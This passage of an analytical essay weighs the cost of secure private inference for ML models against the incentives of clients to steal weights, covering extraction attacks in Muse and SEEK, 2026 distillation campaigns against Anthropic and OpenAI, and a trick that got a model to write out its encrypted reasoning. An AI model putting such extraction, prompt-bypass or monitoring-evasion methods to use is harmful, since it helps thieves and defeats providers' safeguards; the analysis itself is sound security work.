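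*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces how quickly data grows as more parties join. The data for non-linear steps grew with the square of the number of parties in earlier protocols, but in SMASH it grows in proportion to the number of parties. SMASH also runs up to 18.9 times faster than frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML. These results are progress on malicious security for language models, but they do not show how much slower SMASH is than a semi-honest equivalent.

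### The larger cost of private inference itself

These overheads all apply to a process that is already slow. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 128-token input needs about 28 billion operations. A desktop processor can complete them in about a tenth of a second. BumbleBee takes 185 seconds, almost 2,000 times as long, and provides only semi-honest security.

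The ratio for GPT-2 is similar. With 64 input tokens, BumbleBee took 124 seconds, and SHAFT, another semi-honest system from 2025, took 116 seconds including preprocessing. SHAFT also needs a trusted dealer. Ordinary inference would take well under a tenth of a second on the same kind of processor.

Fewer figures exist for language models as large as Meta's Llama. In 2023, PUMA, a semi-honest system with three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A single graphics processor ordinarily produces dozens of tokens per second from such a model, so PUMA was around 10,000 times slower.

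Recent work still treats speed as the main obstacle. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) attributes the delay to the non-linear operations. According to *FuseFSS* (2026), inference split between two non-colluding servers is usually much slower than ordinary inference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that running modern large language models under cryptography "remains impractical at present".

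### From one query to a million

A price list makes these ratios easier to judge. Suppose a provider classifies texts with BERT using BumbleBee, and its clients connect from outside its data centre. In the wide-area test by Cheng and colleagues, one query took 292 seconds and 6.4 gigabytes. Assume that a server costs $0.50 an hour, that half the data leaves the provider's cloud, and that the cloud company charges $0.05 for each outgoing gigabyte:

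- Server time: 292 ÷ 3,600 × $0.50 = $0.04
- Data: 3.2 × $0.05 = $0.16

The provider pays about $0.20 per query, and four fifths of that is for data. The next table shows the whole amount multiplied by three possible overheads for protection against deviating parties.

| Overhead | Cost per query | Cost per million queries | Extra cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (semi-honest) | $0.20 | $200,000 | None |
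| 1.5 | $0.30 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $0.80 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| 15 | $3.00 | $3,000,000 | $2,800,000 |

Mosformer's overhead is slightly above 1.5 over both phases. Fusion's is about 4 for a batch of 32 queries, and the usual figure for Muse is 15.

At the same server price, a million ordinary queries would cost about $14 in computing time. Adding privacy against a semi-honest party therefore causes by far the largest relative increase in cost. However, a further overhead of 4 or 15 times adds more dollars than the move to private inference did, because it multiplies a bill that is already large.

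Data charges also change how protocols compare on price. A protocol that took 2.2 times as long as BumbleBee but sent 15 times as much data, roughly Muse's profile, would cost about $2.49 per query, more than twelve times the price of semi-honest BumbleBee. If both sides rented machines in the same data centre and paid nothing for transfers, it would cost little more than twice as much.

Whether a provider can afford these protocols depends on what it charges. At these prices, a company that earns several dollars per medical scan could absorb a fourfold overhead, but one that earns a fraction of a cent for sorting an email could not afford even the semi-honest protocol.

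## When deviating pays

Paying for protection makes sense only if somebody would otherwise deviate. For a party that cares only about money, and that treats a one in ten chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $100,000, deviating pays if

(1 − d)·G > d·s·P + c

The left side is the expected gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected penalty plus the cost of the attempt.

- G is the gain from a successful attack, beyond what the party could get within the rules.
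- d is the chance that someone detects the attack in time to stop it.
- s is the chance that detection leads to a penalty.
- P is the penalty in money, including damages, lost contracts and lost reputation.
- c is the cost of the attack, such as skilled labour and query fees.

G is easy to overstate. For a client, it is only the extra value of an exact copy over one built from permitted queries, plus the savings on queries. G also includes only what the attacker can earn, which may be far less than what the victim loses. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of stolen bank passwords, which sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers.

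The chance of detection has to be calculated over the whole attack. If an attack takes 100 queries and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the provider has an 87% chance of catching the client by the last one.

### Where the rule comes from

The economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In his model, a convicted offender pays the fine but keeps the proceeds, which would change the left side of the rule from (1 − d)·G to G. Using G fits cases where the provider discovers the theft after the client already has the weights, while (1 − d)·G fits a protocol that stops at the first false message, before the secret leaks.

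Becker also showed that raising the chance of conviction by a given percentage deters risk-neutral offenders exactly as much as raising the fine by that percentage. When a protocol stops the attacks it detects, raising the chance of detection deters even these offenders more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, because detection also removes the gain.

Cryptographers have reached similar rules by treating protocols as games. In *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, Schwartzbach (2021) gives an honest run a value of 1 and a failed cheat a value of 0. Cheating is then worthwhile if (1 − ε)·u > 1, where u is the value of a successful cheat and ε is the deterrence factor, the minimum chance that the protocol catches a cheat. The rule above leaves out the value of an honest run because a single prediction is usually worth little compared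 with the weights.

Schwartzbach changes this result by adding deposits that a cheat forfeits. The same model covers the "adversarial level agreements" of George and Kamara, which fix in advance the damages that each party owes for deviating. But these payments cannot deter deviations that nobody can observe, and Schwartzbach leaves out parties who submit false inputs because a payment scheme generally cannot detect them. A provider that follows the protocol but runs a cheaper model than it promised is one of these parties. Without a separate test of the model, d is zero, and the substitution pays whenever it saves more than it costs to arrange.

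*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game between a designer, who publishes a protocol, and an outside attacker, who studies it and picks the most profitable attack. The attacker earns one amount for breaking privacy and another for breaking correctness, each multiplied by its probability, and pays for every party it corrupts. Suppose three servers hold shares of a hospital's scan, and any two of them can reconstruct it. An attack on privacy is then profitable only if the scan is worth more to the attacker than the cost of corrupting two servers. A designer who cannot make every attack unprofitable can still choose the protocol that minimises the attacker's profit.

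### What the provider should pay for

Even if deviating would pay for some client, protection may cost the provider more than the theft would. The provider should buy stronger security if

(v − v′)·L > k·Q

Here v is the chance that a deviation causes a loss while the model is in service, v′ is the same chance under the stronger protocol, and L is the size of the loss. Q is the number of queries, and k is the extra cost per query.

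This is a simple case of the Gordon–Loeb model for setting security budgets, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains. A company keeps spending as long as each further dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company has a 20% chance of losing $100 million, and its first $1 million of spending reduces the expected loss by $10 million. The fourth million reduces it by only about $1 million, so the company stops there.

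The model's best-known result is that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection. That limit depends on how quickly returns diminish, and later work found cases where it fails. It also does not apply to a choice between two protocols, because the provider buys either all of the extra protection or none. Such a provider could reasonably spend up to the full reduction in its expected loss.

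*Investing in Cybersecurity* also distinguishes a company's own losses from other people's. A diagnostic company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting scans, because patients bear much of the harm from a leak.

The number of clients matters because the weights need to leak only once. If each of n clients independently has a chance r of carrying out a successful attack, then

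v = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is one in 100,000, a service with 50 clients has a 0.05% chance of losing its weights, but a service with 100,000 clients has a 63% chance. The provider can therefore take little assurance from the typical client's honesty and has to worry about whichever client has the most to gain and the least to fear from deviating.

Herley argues that ordinary internet users can ignore many attacks because they far outnumber attackers, who have to find the few targets worth their time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that mass attacks must be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. A company with a valuable model lacks this protection because it is a single target that every attacker can find.

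More clients also send more queries, which raises the cost of protection. Once a leak is almost certain, additional clients add to that cost without adding much to the risk, although L may grow with the business.

### Two illustrations

The figures in these examples are invented. In the first, 50 hospitals under contract use a small diagnostic model. In the second, 100,000 anonymous clients use a model that cost $50 million to train. Both services run a semi-honest protocol, but the provider has a 10% chance of discovering an attack in time, for example through a tip from an employee.

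| | Known hospital | Anonymous client |
|---|---|---|
| Gain beyond permitted copying (G) | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of detection (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that detection leads to a penalty (s) | 80% | 1% |
| Penalty (P) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the attack (c) | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected gain, (1 − d)·G | $180,000 | $4.5 million |
| Expected penalty and cost, d·s·P + c | $450,000 | $105,000 |
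| Does deviating pay? | No | Yes |

Only the penalty makes the attack unprofitable for the hospital. Without it, the attack would cost $50,000 and would easily be profitable. The hospital would break even if the penalty fell from $5 million to about $1.6 million.

Whether the attack pays for an anonymous client depends mainly on the gain. Even if the provider raised s to 80% by checking every client's identity, the right side would be only $500,000. Better detection would help more. To make the attack unprofitable, the provider would have to catch 97% of attacks by anonymous clients, or 54% of attacks by identified ones. Checking identities therefore helps a great deal, but only if the protocol also catches cheating.

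Another possible remedy is to have parties deposit money before the protocol starts and lose it if they cheat. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) proposes this because a damaged reputation means little to someone who can return under a new digital identity. Deposits would raise s to 100%, but with a 10% chance of detection the deposit would have to be $44 million. Even with a 90% chance, it would be about $440,000, which hardly any ordinary client would put down to use an online service.

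The provider's decision is closer in both cases. Suppose each hospital has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking successfully anyway, perhaps because an employee misjudges the risk. The chance of a leak is then about 4.9%, and if a leak would cost the provider $1 million, the expected loss is $49,000. At the $0.20 per query estimated earlier for BumbleBee, a stronger protocol that costs 1.5 times as much adds $0.10 per query, or $100,000 over a million queries. Even if it stopped every attack, it would be worth buying only if the hospitals sent fewer than about 490,000 queries in total.

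Now suppose one anonymous client in 100,000 attacks successfully, and a leak would cost the provider $20 million. The expected loss is $12.6 million. If the clients send 10 million queries and each costs $1 under the semi-honest protocol, an overhead of 1.5× adds $5 million and is worth paying, but an overhead of 4× adds $30 million, which is more than the expected loss. The provider breaks even at about 2.3×, so its choice depends on which protocol it can get, even though the client has an overwhelming incentive to attack.

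### Objections to reasoning from incentives

Nobody has good data for most of these terms, but a rough limit is often enough. The provider in the first example only needs to know whether the penalty exceeds $1.6 million. Most of Garay and colleagues' results likewise need only bounds on what an attacker could gain. *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols* identifies which participants must want a protocol to remain secure, without using amounts.

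This reply works less well for the small probabilities in the provider's test. If one anonymous client in a million attacks, rather than one in 100,000, the chance of a leak falls from 63% to under 10%, and the expected loss falls to $1.9 million. Protection at $5 million then costs more than the expected loss. Providers are unlikely to have enough evidence to tell these two rates apart.

Detection rates are also hard to estimate because attackers adapt to the checks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes schemes in which operators of untrusted machines risk losing their payment if their answers stray too far from the correct one. These schemes avoid the computation that cryptographic checks require but depend on assumptions about dishonest operators' incentives, which later work partly relaxes. The survey warns that a machine might return model weights very close to the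 correct ones that still produce wrong predictions on chosen inputs. A provider that measures d with crude attacks could badly overestimate its chance of catching a subtle one.

Some adversaries ignore penalties. A claim for damages will not deter an intelligence agency that wants a foreign company's model. The rule can still describe this case, with P near zero and G very large, and the attack is then worthwhile. Only a protocol that prevents the attack, or makes it very expensive, will help.

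An intruder who takes over an honest hospital's computer also escapes the penalty, because the hospital gets the blame. Garay and colleagues designed their model partly for cases like this, where participants trust one another but fear an outsider. If each of the 50 hospitals had a 1% chance of having such an intruder, the chance of a leak would rise from about 5% to more than 40%, and the expected loss would exceed $400,000. The provider should then pay the $100,000 for protection, even though it trusts every hospital. One per cent may well be too high for a small diagnostic model, since a criminal inside a hospital's network can usually find something easier to sell than the model.

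A protocol may also stay in use long after the estimate that justified it has gone out of date. If someone published free software for the attack, the hospital would still face an expected penalty of $400,000, which exceeds its $200,000 gain, so deviating still wouldn't pay. But if the gain rose to $500,000, the hospital would break even by deviating. A provider can recalculate every year and switch protocols, but it cannot take back weights that have already leaked. The problem lasts longer for inputs, because a patient's scan can remain sensitive for decades after the model that processed it is obsolete.

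Many cryptographers prefer not to guess about motives. As *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) explains, cryptography traditionally demands protection against the worst possible behaviour, while game theory assumes that people pursue their own interests. Relying on incentives also makes it harder to combine components safely. Garay and colleagues show that some earlier game-theoretic protocols, which assumed ideal communication channels, fail when designers replace those channels with real cryptographic ones. In their framework, a designer can safely substitute a component that is secure in the ordinary sense, but a component secure only against profit-seeking attackers comes with a weaker guarantee. Private inference combines many components, so it is safer to prove each one secure in the ordinary sense and use incentives only to choose between complete protocols.

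Aumann and Lindell introduced covert security in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Its guarantee holds whatever the cheating party's motives, which matter only when someone decides whether the deterrence factor is high enough. Aumann and Lindell expect companies to fear the embarrassment and bad press of being caught, but they do not assume that this fear outweighs every possible gain from cheating.

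Refusing to consider motives can also hurt clients. A provider that insists on full malicious security but cannot afford it may offer no private inference at all, and its clients will then have to upload their inputs unprotected or go without the model.

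## Would clients attack the model owner?

In Muse, Lehmkuhl and colleagues distrust the clients more than the provider because there is only one provider, while the clients are many, have different motives and can easily stay anonymous. In their experiment, a deviating client needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries to extract the model than the best black-box attack known in 2021. This shows what a dishonest client could do, but the number of clients, their motives and their anonymity depend on how the provider sells its service.

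### What deviating adds to an attack

Black-box extraction is difficult largely because ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so a client who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether a value inside the network was −7 or −700.

In a protocol like Delphi, the client can bypass the ReLU. Suppose the hidden value is −7. The client adds 100 to its share before the ReLU, so the two shares add up to 93, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its new share, which restores the value to −7. If the client does this at every layer, only the linear steps remain. The provider doesn't notice, because a random number plus 100 still looks random.

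*SEEK* (2022), which presents a related attack, says that Muse's attack needs 1/n queries per weight, where n is the number of classes. This is probably because each answer contains a score for every class, and each score supplies one equation. A classifier with a million weights and ten classes would take about 100,000 queries. If each query cost $0.20, the attacker would pay $20,000, while an attack that needed 22 to 312 times as many queries would cost between $440,000 and $6.2 million. But at $3 per scan, even the deviating client would pay $300,000, more than the hospital in the earlier example stood to gain.

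The ratio compares Muse's attack with a 2020 attack that tries to reconstruct the weights, not one that trains a new model to give similar answers. The slides also report that Muse's attack worked on networks 100 times deeper, with 60 times as many parameters, so the query counts must come from networks small enough for both attacks. Muse was built for image classifiers that use ReLU, so applying the ratio to a large language model would require further work.

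Recovering the exact weights may also be less useful than it sounds. As *SEEK* explains, nobody can recover them from the answers of an ordinary, unencrypted service, because different sets of weights can produce the same answers. For instance, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes no answer. A deviating client can recover the original arrangement, but an equivalent one would work just as well for a thief who only wants to run the model.

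Returning only the predicted class would not be enough to protect the provider's model. It would withhold the scores that Muse's attack uses, but *SEEK* attacks services that return only the class.

An attacker could start from the code that Lehmkuhl and colleagues published, which includes both the extraction attack and their defence, Muse. They warn that Muse is an academic prototype that is not ready for production, and that some components necessary for full security are unfinished. A provider would have to complete it before using it.

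### Contracts and open sign-up

The applications in Muse's slides are a baby monitor that alerts parents and a home camera that recognises visitors. The premises are reasonable for consumer products like these. Hardly any parent wants the weights of a baby monitor, but a rival manufacturer can buy the same monitor, and it takes only one client extracting the weights to leak them.

The arguments for expecting clients to attack are much weaker when a company sells diagnoses to 50 hospitals. The provider knows each client's name and has a fair idea of what it wants. A hospital's research department might still want its own copy of the model, but the provider knows whom to hold responsible. Only the experimental result still applies unchanged, since the attack works equally well for a hospital.

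A contract does not establish who is sending the queries, though. A provider that sells through a reseller has a contract with the reseller and may know nothing about the people using the model through it. A plausible affiliation is also weak evidence of who a client is. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has had to tighten verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

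Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had been training on outputs from OpenAI's models. The episode suggests that well-known companies with plenty to lose also copy, not only anonymous clients. It is poor evidence that xAI would commit something closer to theft, because Interconnects regards training on rivals' outputs as a long-standing grey area.

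The assumption that one provider both owns the model and runs the server can also fail, because model owners often rent their servers. *SONNI*, by Sperling and Kulkarni, describes an undetectable way to steal a model from homomorphically encrypted inference when a third party's server does the computation. A model owner who rents servers therefore has to consider the server's operator as a possible attacker, as well as the clients.

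### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best evidence of what clients will do comes from ordinary, unencrypted services. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

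That is just under 700 exchanges per account, which is not suspicious for a busy user. The developers got access through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' queries with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

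OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that all three companies considered the activity a breach of contract under their terms of service. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House's science office found in April that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. It describes a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions that firms bought in bulk and shared among developers, and software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Some firms also tested the answers to check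 whether a provider was deliberately degrading them.

Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was available until the second half of that year. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, but that does not resolve the conflict in dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. The agencies may have good evidence for the general pattern, but their details need checking.

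The most interesting case for private inference is an attack that OpenAI made public on 30 September. Some OpenAI models reason in text that the company returns to users only in encrypted form. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the attackers copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down.

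The operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* exploited a missing check, and the company stressed that they "did not break our encryption" or get into a database. The client held something it could not read but could send it back in a place the designers had not intended. A client in Delphi is in a similar position, because it holds shares it cannot interpret and nothing forces it to return them unaltered. OpenAI's repair also resembles the checksums in client-malicious protocols. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the system now ties the reasoning to the messages before it and drops the reasoning if the client edits one of them.

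This campaign is the closest publicly known case to protocol deviation, but it didn't involve a private inference protocol. OpenAI could also read every prompt, which helped it find the pattern and end the campaign within four weeks.

### How far the evidence goes

None of the three firms that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but the article includes no reply. These missing responses don't show that the accusations are true, and outsiders have had little opportunity to check them.

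Anthropic explained how it reached its conclusions. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and found that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, citing security, and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also presents the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

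The benefit of the copying is even harder to establish. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that outsiders can't easily measure what a campaign adds to a model, and that the benefit probably varies with the ability being copied and the developer's skill. Interconnects regards distillation as standard industry practice and cites Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are largely distilled from Chinese ones. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development therefore goes well beyond the public evidence.

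This dispute matters less for a provider choosing a protocol than for trade policy, because a client decides whether to attack based on what it expects to gain. Several firms evidently expected to gain enough to pay for millions of queries and risk being exposed.

The figure of 24,000 false accounts also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company with innocent plans would also have needed a proxy, and some of the accounts carried other customers' traffic. Even so, the campaigns support Muse's premise about anonymity in services with open sign-up, since the false identities lasted long enough for the firms to collect their data. In several cases, however, the firms were later identified.

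The accounts of the 2026 campaigns do not report anyone deviating from a cryptographic protocol. The attacks of that kind in the literature, including those in *Muse*, *SEEK* and *SONNI*, are research demonstrations, and the literature records none against a commercial private inference service. This is weak evidence that clients are honest, because few commercial services use such protocols to hide a model's weights, so there has been little to attack. A provider that ran a semi-honest protocol would also have no way to notice an altered share, and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

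### Why deviate if permitted queries are enough?

The firms in the 2026 campaigns wanted to give their own models abilities in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Permitted queries are very convenient for this because they require no knowledge of cryptography, work on every provider's model, and let the buyer choose the subjects. Exact weights would have been worth more, since their holder could run the model without paying for queries, but the firms got enough from queries to keep making them.

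Private inference changes this comparison because queries are so slow. At PUMA's five minutes per token, one installation would take about 150,000 years to process 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. For now, nobody can distil a large language model through this kind of private inference on the scale of the 2026 campaigns. The slowness also makes providers of large models the least likely to offer it.

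A small classifier has no such protection. Running 100,000 queries would take about 17 days on 20 parallel servers, at the 292 seconds per query measured for BumbleBee. An attacker who needed 22 times as many queries would wait just over a year. The saving from deviation is therefore large, and it grows if the provider raises the price per query or limits the number of queries.

Deviating may also be safer for the attacker. Sending 100,000 queries stands out less than sending 2.2 million, and under a semi-honest protocol the altered shares themselves leave no trace. A skilled attacker who wants the exact weights of a small model therefore has good reasons to deviate. An attacker who only wants a model that performs about as well may need far fewer permitted queries than exact extraction does, in which case Muse's ratio doesn't show which method is cheaper.

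Client-malicious security lets the provider catch an altered share almost every time, which changes the first kind of attacker's choice but not the second's.

### What the provider can no longer see

Providers of ordinary services have become better at stopping distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) clarifies that this amount is the number of tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract.

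Most of the improvement comes from controlling access to that reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence. New accounts on Anthropic's API can no longer edit Claude's earlier output. Attackers had used such edits to try one trick after another on the same reasoning. A two-stage classifier, a model that sorts requests into suspicious and harmless, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it, and wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying and charges them for the blocked requests.

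When the amount of reasoning a distiller can collect falls by 90 to 99%, the usefulness of distillation need not fall by as much. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the second scored 71.8%. So a distiller who gets only summaries may still end up with a capable model, though a weaker one.

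OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported comparable progress in November. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also bans linked accounts together, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

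Many of these defences depend on reading what clients write and what the model answers. Private inference exists to prevent exactly that.

| Defence | What the provider needs to see | Under private inference |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious prompts | The prompt | Lost in its usual form |
| Scanning answers for leaked reasoning | The answer | Lost in its usual form |
| Matching similar prompts across accounts | Prompts from many clients | Lost |
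| Linking accounts by payment, network address or timing | Account and connection data | Available, unless the service hides these too |
| Limiting queries | A count for each account | Available |
| Giving suspected accounts worse answers | Which account is asking | Available, unless the provider has committed to one model |

The provider's most serious loss is probably the ability to match prompts across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. It becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and a provider that sees only ciphertexts or random shares cannot tell that the prompts are similar.

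The provider could put a filter inside the private computation, so that the model refuses whenever a hidden classifier flags the prompt. This would add to an already heavy computation. The filter would also check each prompt separately, and the data analyst's prompt would pass. To ban an account, the provider would have to learn how often the filter had flagged its prompts, and each report would reveal something about an input that is meant to be secret.

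Protecting the model's reasoning raises a similar difficulty. A private protocol could keep the intermediate text divided into shares and reveal only the final answer. If it instead gave the client each token as the model produced it, the client would have the full reasoning without cheating. O’Shei objects to hiding the reasoning, arguing that honest clients pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

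A provider can still limit queries under private inference, but the limits do little unless it can prevent one client from opening thousands of accounts under false identities. If each account were allowed 1,000 queries a month, 24,000 accounts could send 24 million a month, more than all the exchanges Anthropic counted from the three Chinese developers.

The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A provider could do this privately by running a weaker model for accounts it distrusts. To the client, this is the same substitution a dishonest provider would make to save money, and an honest client who was wrongly suspected would have no way to know. Conan would prevent this substitution by making the provider commit to one model in advance.

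Malicious security doesn't restore the monitoring that a provider loses with private inference, and a client can distill the model without deviating from the protocol. A provider could therefore add protection against altered shares and still be easier to copy than a competitor with an ordinary service, at least where private inference is fast enough to make copying practical.

The remaining signals identify clients. Anthropic found shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the DeepSeek accounts, and it used network addresses and other request data to identify who was behind the campaigns. Private inference can leave all of this visible. Apple's lookups hide much of it as well, but Apple has no secret model to protect there. A provider that gave users of a valuable model the same anonymity would have almost no way to recognise a distiller.

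## How the value of the weights changes the threat

The firms in the 2026 distillation campaigns obtained only answers and had to train their own models on them. Someone who steals the weights immediately has an exact copy and can run it without query fees, usage limits or the risk of a ban. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture besides the weights. It estimates that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens for a leading model. Most private inference protocols already reveal the architecture to every client.

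A thief can also retrain the copy. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely. Having the weights also makes it easier to find inputs that fool the original model, which matters if the model screens payments for fraud.

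### What a copy is worth

A thief who wants to use a model gains at most what it would cost to get an equally good one another way. For a small specialised classifier, that cost is mostly data. Training an image classifier the size of ResNet50 takes less than a day on one graphics processor and costs well under $100. But if the classifier needs 50,000 labelled scans and a specialist charges $4 per label, labelling costs $200,000.

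A client with its own scans can also have the service label them, then train a copy of the model on the labels. This takes 50,000 permitted queries, while the attack in *Muse* would need about 100,000 to recover the weights of a model with a million weights and ten classes. On these figures, the attack costs about twice as much as permitted copying at any price per query, so it makes sense only for a client that wants the exact weights or has too few scans to train a copy.

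A provider makes a fine-tuned open-weight model by taking a model that anyone can download and training it further for a particular task. Only the changes are secret, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. Computing the changes is cheap. Fine-tuning 13 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a current graphics processor can do in under six hours for less than $20. The training examples could cost far more. At $20 each, 20,000 examples from experts would cost $400,000.

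A client who knows the base model needs to recover only the changes made by fine-tuning, which can be compact. Low-rank adaptation, a common fine-tuning method, stores the change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights as two tables of 4,096 by 16, which hold 131,072 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. In principle, a deviating client would have 128 times fewer unknowns to solve for, so a fine-tuned model may be easier to extract than its size suggests.

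Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the cost of a final training run from energy use and hardware depreciation. Across 45 leading models, it found that this cost grew 2.4-fold a year. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch's data and puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. That growth is slower, closer to a doubling every year.

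The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. A competitor who already knows what works can skip many of the experiments. Published figures can also be misleading. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for one final run, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

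| Model | Main cost of replacing it | Rough saving for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Small specialised classifier | Labelled data | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Training examples | Tens of thousands to about $1 million |
| Frontier model | Experiments and the final run | Hundreds of millions to several billion dollars |

These savings include whatever the thief could have gained from permitted queries alone. Few thieves could realize the largest savings. A rival developer or a government could use a frontier model, but a criminal gang would need many servers and customers willing to buy from it. Reselling stolen access to language models is an easier business for gangs. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) cites research by Google's security teams that puts the fraudulent charges at up to $100,000 a day.

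### How quickly the value fades

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $250 million to match after eight months and about $63 million after two years, even without cheaper hardware. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that falling costs also make a capability worth acquiring for more actors. More actors can then build the capability instead of stealing it.

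Open-weight models limit the value further because they are free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found closed models more capable on average, but the best open-weight models are now only months behind. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

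Suppose an equally good free model appears eight months after a proprietary model's release. A thief who takes the proprietary weights three months after release and spends two months getting them to run has three months left before the free model appears. A thief who takes them before release has longer. Three months may be enough for an intelligence agency that wants the model for a particular operation.

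The lag measures general ability, so it is a poor guide to specialised classifiers. If a hospital trained its model on scans that nobody else has, free models may not match it for years. A small model can therefore hold its value longer than a frontier model, although it is initially worth far less.

### Who would try to steal them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions when they extended the framework from weights to research know-how. RAND does not rate how easily each class could be deterred, so the last column is an inference from what the attackers have to lose.

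| Class | Typical operation | Would a legal or reputational penalty deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Usually, if the provider can trace the attack |
| OC2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Sometimes, but many work anonymously |
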